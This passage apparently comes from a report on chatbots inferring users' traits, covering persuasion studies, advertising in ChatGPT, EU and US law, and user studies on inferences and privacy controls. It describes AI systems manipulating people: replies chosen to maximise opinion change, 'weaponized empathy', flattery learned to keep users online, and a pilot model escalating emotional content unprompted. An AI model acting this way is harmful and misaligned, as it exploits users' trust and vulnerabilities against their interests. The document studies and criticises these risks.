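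A system can also learn from users' reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, close to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that large companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points.

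The predictor had learned what works on people in general, given the conversation so far. A version that also received personal information added less than a point. A commercial system could also learn from one user's reactions over months, for instance that compliments about her integrity keep her online longest. It would not need to represent this as a trait, so a list of her stored traits might show nothing unusual.

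### Weaponized empathy

Yun and colleagues, who ran the study with the chatbot Day, use the term "weaponized empathy" for responses that sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) calls it a deceptive design pattern that uses memory, personalisation and awareness of values to persuade. A system can reflect someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. In the example of the departing worker, the flattery is more effective because the system correctly understands that she takes pride in her integrity.

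People also use empathy to influence one another, but Yun and colleagues argue that human motives, such as status or affection, are at least familiar, and that people can read faces and sense when something is wrong. A chatbot offers only text, its objectives come from training that users can't inspect, and it has no reputation or feelings at stake. Even participants who could read the model's reasoning had no way to tell whose interests it served.

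This reply is only partly convincing. People are often poor at detecting lies, even face to face, and the company behind a chatbot has a reputation and a familiar motive, money. The comparison is stronger on scale and memory. A chatbot can recall months of confidences with a million users at once, whereas a manipulative friend has limited time and attention.

The study of Day had no hidden objective and did not try to manipulate anyone, so it identifies a risk but does not measure it. Yun and colleagues propose that systems keep supportive content separate from suggestions and make their intentions visible. Making intentions visible may not be enough, since disclosure did little to reduce the influence in the experiments with adverts and stocks. Separating support from suggestions would at least prevent a chatbot from directly using a user's distress to sell something.

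### Campaigns and relationships

In the beauty retailer's campaign, matching produced about 27 more purchases per million people than showing the adverts at random would have. That gain is worthwhile for a business if the profiling is cheap. Personalised messages are also hard to monitor because no outsider sees all the versions.

For political campaigns, however, profiles add little to a model's persuasive power. A campaign trying to change opinions would gain about five times as much from telling its model to use evidence as from giving it personal information. Rules that stopped campaigns from profiling voters would protect privacy but leave most of that power in place. Most of these figures come from GPT-4 and other models much less capable than those of December 2026, and newer models may be more persuasive with or without a profile.

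Influence within one relationship works differently because a chatbot that someone consults every day can choose when to raise a subject, return to it later and correct its mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, so later conversations could build on earlier ones. A user may also trust a familiar chatbot on matters where they would ignore an advert, such as whether to leave a partner.

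Direct evidence is scarce because few experiments last long enough. The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that repeated use can build closeness without a detailed profile. In an earlier two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations without being told to, so they rewrote its instructions to stop it. Another experiment they cite found that an AI's memory of earlier chats made users more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but did not change their social or emotional health.

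The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about general persuasive skill in mass campaigns, and about users' trust in long relationships, than about accurate personality scores in either. These two risks can combine, since a company with millions of trusting users could nudge them all slightly in the same direction, and each conversation would look like ordinary advice.

### Advertising in chatbots

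Advertising gives companies a direct reason to influence what users do after a conversation. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended adverts to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT adverts were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year.

ChatGPT shows adverts to people on its Free and Go plans. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it picks them from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers.

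Excluding memories from advert selection prevents a stored personality profile from affecting which advert is chosen, but an advert can still exploit a user's anxiety. A person who has spent five messages worrying about debt has revealed their state of mind in the current conversation. A loan advert would match the topic and reach them when they were least able to judge it. Whether the system shows that advert depends on which subjects it excludes and how it interprets intent, not on whether it has a profile.

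In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advert. The adverts are clearly labelled, so users know who is paying. But a sponsored agent can answer objections and adapt its arguments, and in the political experiments a conversation changed opinions considerably more than a written message did. The agents also operate within a product that reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

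Paid influence is harder to notice when it affects the recommendation itself. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve language models steered towards sponsored products and found that users could defeat the steering with a short prompt asking for a table. The office worker could ask for a table before buying a password manager, if she is suspicious enough of the first recommendation to do so.

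## Legal limits and user control

Suppose a chatbot adds one more sentence to the office worker's profile: "This user is anxious and conformist." The laws that apply depend on where she lives, whether "anxious" means a mood or an illness, and how the company uses the sentence.

### The sentence under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A chatbot's assessment of a worker is likewise her personal data, whether or not it is true.

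Inferring a user's personality or values from what she writes counts as profiling under the GDPR. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. Recording that a user works in an office because she said so is not profiling, since it doesn't evaluate her. Profiling is legal, but the company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests do not outweigh.

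A user can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about her, which is how the ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues obtained their memory entries. This works for stored sentences, but a guess that exists only as activations while the model writes a reply is usually gone before she could ask for it.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company may process such data only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. The Court of Justice has applied this rule to facts that nobody stated. In *OT* (2022), it held that publishing the name of a person's spouse can indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the rule applies even if the information revealed is wrong.

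If a system infers that a worker has an anxiety disorder, that is probably health data even if the inference is wrong. An inference that the worker is nervous about handover notes probably is not. Storing inferences can make this distinction harder to maintain. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied ChatGPT logs from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT's memory condensed passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The label "conformist" does not fall into a protected category, but a profile of someone's values could come close to describing their religious or philosophical beliefs.

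Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision when lenders rely on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore cover a firm that scores job applicants for conformity, even if an employer formally makes the choice. It almost certainly does not cover a chatbot that only answers a worker in a more soothing tone.

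These details may change. The European Commission's November 2025 package of reforms also covers the GDPR, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

### Correcting an opinion

The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. This is simple for a date of birth, but it is harder to show that a label such as "conformist" is inaccurate. A worker given that label can say she isn't conformist, but that is another self-report, and the company can reply that the label accurately records its model's assessment.

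In *Nowak*, the court said that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. The candidate could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. The right can therefore be used more easily to correct errors in the record than errors of judgement.

In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, the EU's data protection authorities describe a surgery's computer that puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never becomes ill, the label may still be correct as a statement about probability. The authorities say that he can add his own statement to the record.

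Companies have an incentive to record inferences as probabilities. A worker can dispute the factual claim "User is anxious", but "The model estimates a 60% chance that the user is anxious" is harder to correct, even though it is more honest, because the model did make that estimate. She may do better to object to the profiling or ask the company to erase the result, since neither request requires her to prove the sentence false. The company can sometimes refuse, for instance if it shows compelling grounds to continue, but it cannot refuse an objection to direct marketing.

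### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people much more control over the data they supply than over the conclusions companies draw from it. To address this, they propose a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, which either damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and used in important decisions.

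Before using an inference about a user's personality or values, a company would have to show that the source data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the company's purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Users could then challenge an inference as unreasonable without having to prove it false.

The sentence about the worker would be hard to justify. She mentioned her handover notes to get help with an email, and the chatbot can write that email without knowing whether she is conformist. The evidence for accuracy is also weak, since GPT-4's estimates from chats in which it acted as an ordinary assistant had a correlation of only 0.12 with self-reports.

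The proposal would be difficult to apply because a company and its users will often disagree about what is "acceptable" or "relevant". A reliable method can also be wrong about many people. At a correlation of 0.44, a method would clearly beat chance but still place about 35% of users on the wrong side of the average. To measure reliability, the company would also have to collect questionnaire scores, which are further psychological data. Even so, requiring companies to publish error rates would expose many weak inferences that they now store as facts. The EU has not adopted the proposal as a general right.

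### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than personal data as such. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, two of which concern manipulation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm requirement but does not require the system to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.

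The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are non-binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They give the example of a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, to the point of causing significant harm. The bans can apply even if the company did not intend the manipulation, because a system can learn such techniques in training. They could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to flatter people because flattery kept them online.

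The harm requirement excludes most everyday cases. According to the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Small psychological harms can add up. But if a chatbot offers the worker a cheap proofreading plan at 11 p.m. because she is anxious, and she can cancel it the next day, the harm is unlikely to be significant. Using the same technique to sell her a ruinous loan might be illegal.

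The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't protect her either. Anxiety would count only if it amounted to a disability, which the guidelines describe as a long-term impairment. Conformity is not on the list. The guidelines also exclude loneliness, because anyone can experience it, though they say exploiting it may fall under the first ban. Heavy debt, by contrast, can count as a specific economic situation. A system that detected a user's debts and pushed predatory loans would be much closer to the banned practice than one that detected a wish for approval.

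Consumer law fills part of the gap because it can apply to a commercial practice that is merely likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, even if it causes no significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the choice. The average consumer is an odd benchmark for a message written for one person. The guidelines recognise this problem under the AI Act and allow authorities to consider the effect on specific individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms.

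A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. A regulator would also have to show a plausible link between the technique and the user's decision, and between that decision and the harm, when the only record may be one private conversation.

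### Emotions in text

The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used a chatbot to identify anxious employees might seem to break this rule.

The guidelines, however, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore does not apply if the chatbot infers emotion only from the words of a message. It does cover inferring emotion from the rhythm of the keystrokes, and it could apply if the worker switched to voice mode and the system judged her anxiety from her tone.

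The Court of Justice could disagree with this reading. The ban itself refers to systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric data condition from the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems, partly for consistency. The label "conformist" would fall outside the ban in any case, because it describes a value or a trait, not an emotion.

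An employer that used the text to evaluate staff could still come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover tools for recruiting and managing workers. These rules allow this use but require safeguards such as human oversight.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, delayed those safeguards by moving the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It does not change the wording of the bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion inference. It adds two bans, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

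The law firm Cobalt points out that the delay does not affect the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, but not to show users what it has inferred about them.

### The United States

At the start of 2026, the United States had no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a company falsely says it doesn't profile users. Narrower laws cover particular uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that supply reports on people's character or personal characteristics for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. It could cover a business that sold employers a description of a user as "anxious and conformist", but probably not a chatbot company that never shared the description.

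Some states go further. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when they are used to profile someone's "psychological trends", predispositions and attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when a company generated them internally. When profiling is behind a significant decision, Minnesota gives people a right to question the result and learn the reason for it, which resembles part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want.

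Colorado's rules generally require companies to get consent for sensitive inferences, such as those about health or religion. One exception applies when the inference's purpose would be obvious to the user and the company shares it with nobody, uses it for nothing else and deletes it within 24 hours. A company could therefore respond to signs of distress in a conversation without keeping a record that the user is anxious.

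### Showing people what a model infers

Legal rights help only if people know what a system has inferred about them and what they object to. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Their software first extracted observations from a person's messages, such as a request for help with a sick-leave note. It then used these to infer more about the person, such as that they felt pressure to work while ill. It linked each inference to the messages behind it.

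Participants explored the results and chose one inference from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software added the inference it classified as most sensitive in each category. One person had only one inference about relationships, so there were 215 in total. Participants rated each inference for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, surprise and comfort, then discussed and sketched who should have access to it.

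The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and they rated 166 of the 215 inferences (77%) as accurate. One compared the results to a journal. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Inaccurate inferences caused more discomfort than accurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate (about 65%), but with only 15 of the 166 accurate ones (9%). In one of the inaccurate inferences, the software treated a detail from a job advert the participant had pasted in as a fact about them. In another, it treated a single request as a habit.

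Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.7) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.2). One woman responded to an inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." Participants considered 23 of the accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

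Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Comfort averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Participants were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests. Inferences about psychological traits showed no consistent pattern. The questions paired each recipient with only one use, so the ratings can't show whether participants objected to the recipient or to the use.

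The participants wanted different controls for different problems:

| Problem | Control they wanted |
|---|---|
| The inference is wrong | Correct or withdraw it |
| It is right but private | Keep it from other recipients |
| It mattered only for one task | Let it expire |
| An advertiser or outside tool wants it | Ask permission first |

They also used the linked messages to find where a mistake came from. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users should be able to accept or reject an inference before a system relies on it.

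The sample was small, mostly young and familiar with AI, and all participants were willing to upload a chat history to a research tool. The percentages describe inferences that stood out or seemed sensitive rather than a typical selection, and ChatGPT itself might not make the same ones. Nobody checked the inferences against other evidence, so the accuracy ratings are also open to the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague descriptions as true of themselves. This makes participants' objections more informative than their approval.

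### Privacy in the middle of a task

Monteiro and colleagues' participants had time to think about privacy, but people who are trying to finish a task mostly don't, judging by *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). The researchers watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the students were not told that the study was about privacy.

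In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about it. None replaced any details with substitutes or opened the settings for memory and training data, which were in the same place as in ChatGPT. In the second session, a panel appeared when a student tried to send personal details, and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged.

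The students kept details that the chatbot seemed to need, removed those that were easy to remove, and worried more about sharing a social security number than an address. Some believed that sharing one detail was safe because only a combination of details could identify someone. That reasoning works less well against a system that combines clues across months of messages.

The panel also made the settings easier to find, and five students used at least one. But only two turned memory off, and both were unsure what that did. Others kept it on because it saved effort or seemed to improve the answers. After one student turned off both memory and the use of his chats for training, he stopped disguising details, although the chatbot still received everything he typed.

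The panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The documents were also not the students' own. Still, going from no protective steps to eight students using the panel's options is a large change for such a simple reminder. But the panel recognised only six kinds of identifying detail, and only one student looked for anything else to remove. A warning can therefore make people feel that they have dealt with privacy even when it doesn't cover what others could infer about them from their writing.

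### What each control stops

For the sentence "This user is anxious and conformist", the main controls compare as follows:

| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Surprise, and some careless disclosure | The inference itself, if she keeps writing |
| Consent | Profiling of people who refuse | Inferences that nobody foresaw when she agreed |
| Viewing and editing | Errors that she can see and recognise | Hidden guesses, and others already derived from the sentence |
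| Switching memory off | Reuse of the sentence in later chats | Guesses within the current chat |
| Removing personal details | Names and addresses reaching the company | Clues in her subjects and style |
| Limits on purpose | Use by advertisers, insurers or employers | Misuse within the permitted purpose |
| Not inferring | The stored sentence and everything built on it | Guesses that the model makes without being asked |

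Notice and consent are weak on their own because they come too early. When a worker accepts the terms of service, neither she nor the company knows what the model will infer from her handover notes. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memory entries without users explicitly asking it to, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues found among mostly European and American users.

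Asking users about each inference would fix the timing but interrupt them. The interruptions may be infrequent. The 65 people with memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 entries each, so approving every entry would have meant about 32 questions per person over their whole history. Newer systems that keep rewriting a summary would need to ask more often, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

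Users can correct inferred facts about themselves more easily than inferred traits. A worker knows whether she has a manager, but she may not know whether she is more conformist than most people. She can still point out that the inference is based on a single bad week.

Switching memory off is simple, but it also removes useful facts, so most of the students kept it on. Removing personal details protects against identity theft better than against profiling. Rewording tools such as Attribution Shield go further, but age, gender and country could still be guessed even after what users had said about themselves was removed.

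Limits on what companies may use inferences for come closest to what Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted. Unlike editing an inference, they also protect people when the inference is correct. The GDPR already requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in incompatible ways. But outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply, and a purpose like "improving conversations" is broad enough to include keeping the worker online longer. A useful limit would have to name the excluded uses, such as choosing when to make her an offer.

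Not inferring a user's traits is the only control that prevents both psychological statements about the user and their consequences. A developer can stop the memory tool from writing these statements, but the model may still infer traits while it generates an answer. In practice, not inferring means that the system doesn't request, store or use the trait. Developers can test whether the system uses a trait by changing the clues to it in the user's messages and checking whether the answers change.

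### When inference helps the user

A complete ban on inferring traits from what users write would also prevent helpful uses. Someone in danger may not say so directly, and a chatbot that makes no inferences could miss it. Someone with dyslexia or limited English may prefer simpler text without having to explain why each time. Age prediction makes errors, but it exists because many children will not give their real age.

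The law sometimes depends on inference. The Commission expects providers to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, which is difficult if the system isn't allowed to detect that a user is at risk. The ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also lets developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. For example, a developer can't find out whether a chatbot misjudges religious minorities without knowing which users belong to one.

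Most of these benefits, however, don't require a judgement about character. A chatbot can respond to "I can't go on" without recording that the user is neurotic, and it can offer simpler text to everyone or ask who wants it. Asking won't always work, because some people won't disclose a disability and a person in crisis may deny being in crisis. But an inference made for safety can be short-lived and used for only one response, as under Colorado's 24-hour exception.

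Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a chatbot wrongly suspects that the worker is in danger and asks how she is, she can say that she is fine. But she may never learn why its advice has been softer for months if it wrongly stored that she is anxious and conformist. Inference is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is serious, the response is mild and the system discards the guess afterwards. Storing a guess about the worker's personality when she only wanted a polite way to say no meets none of those conditions.
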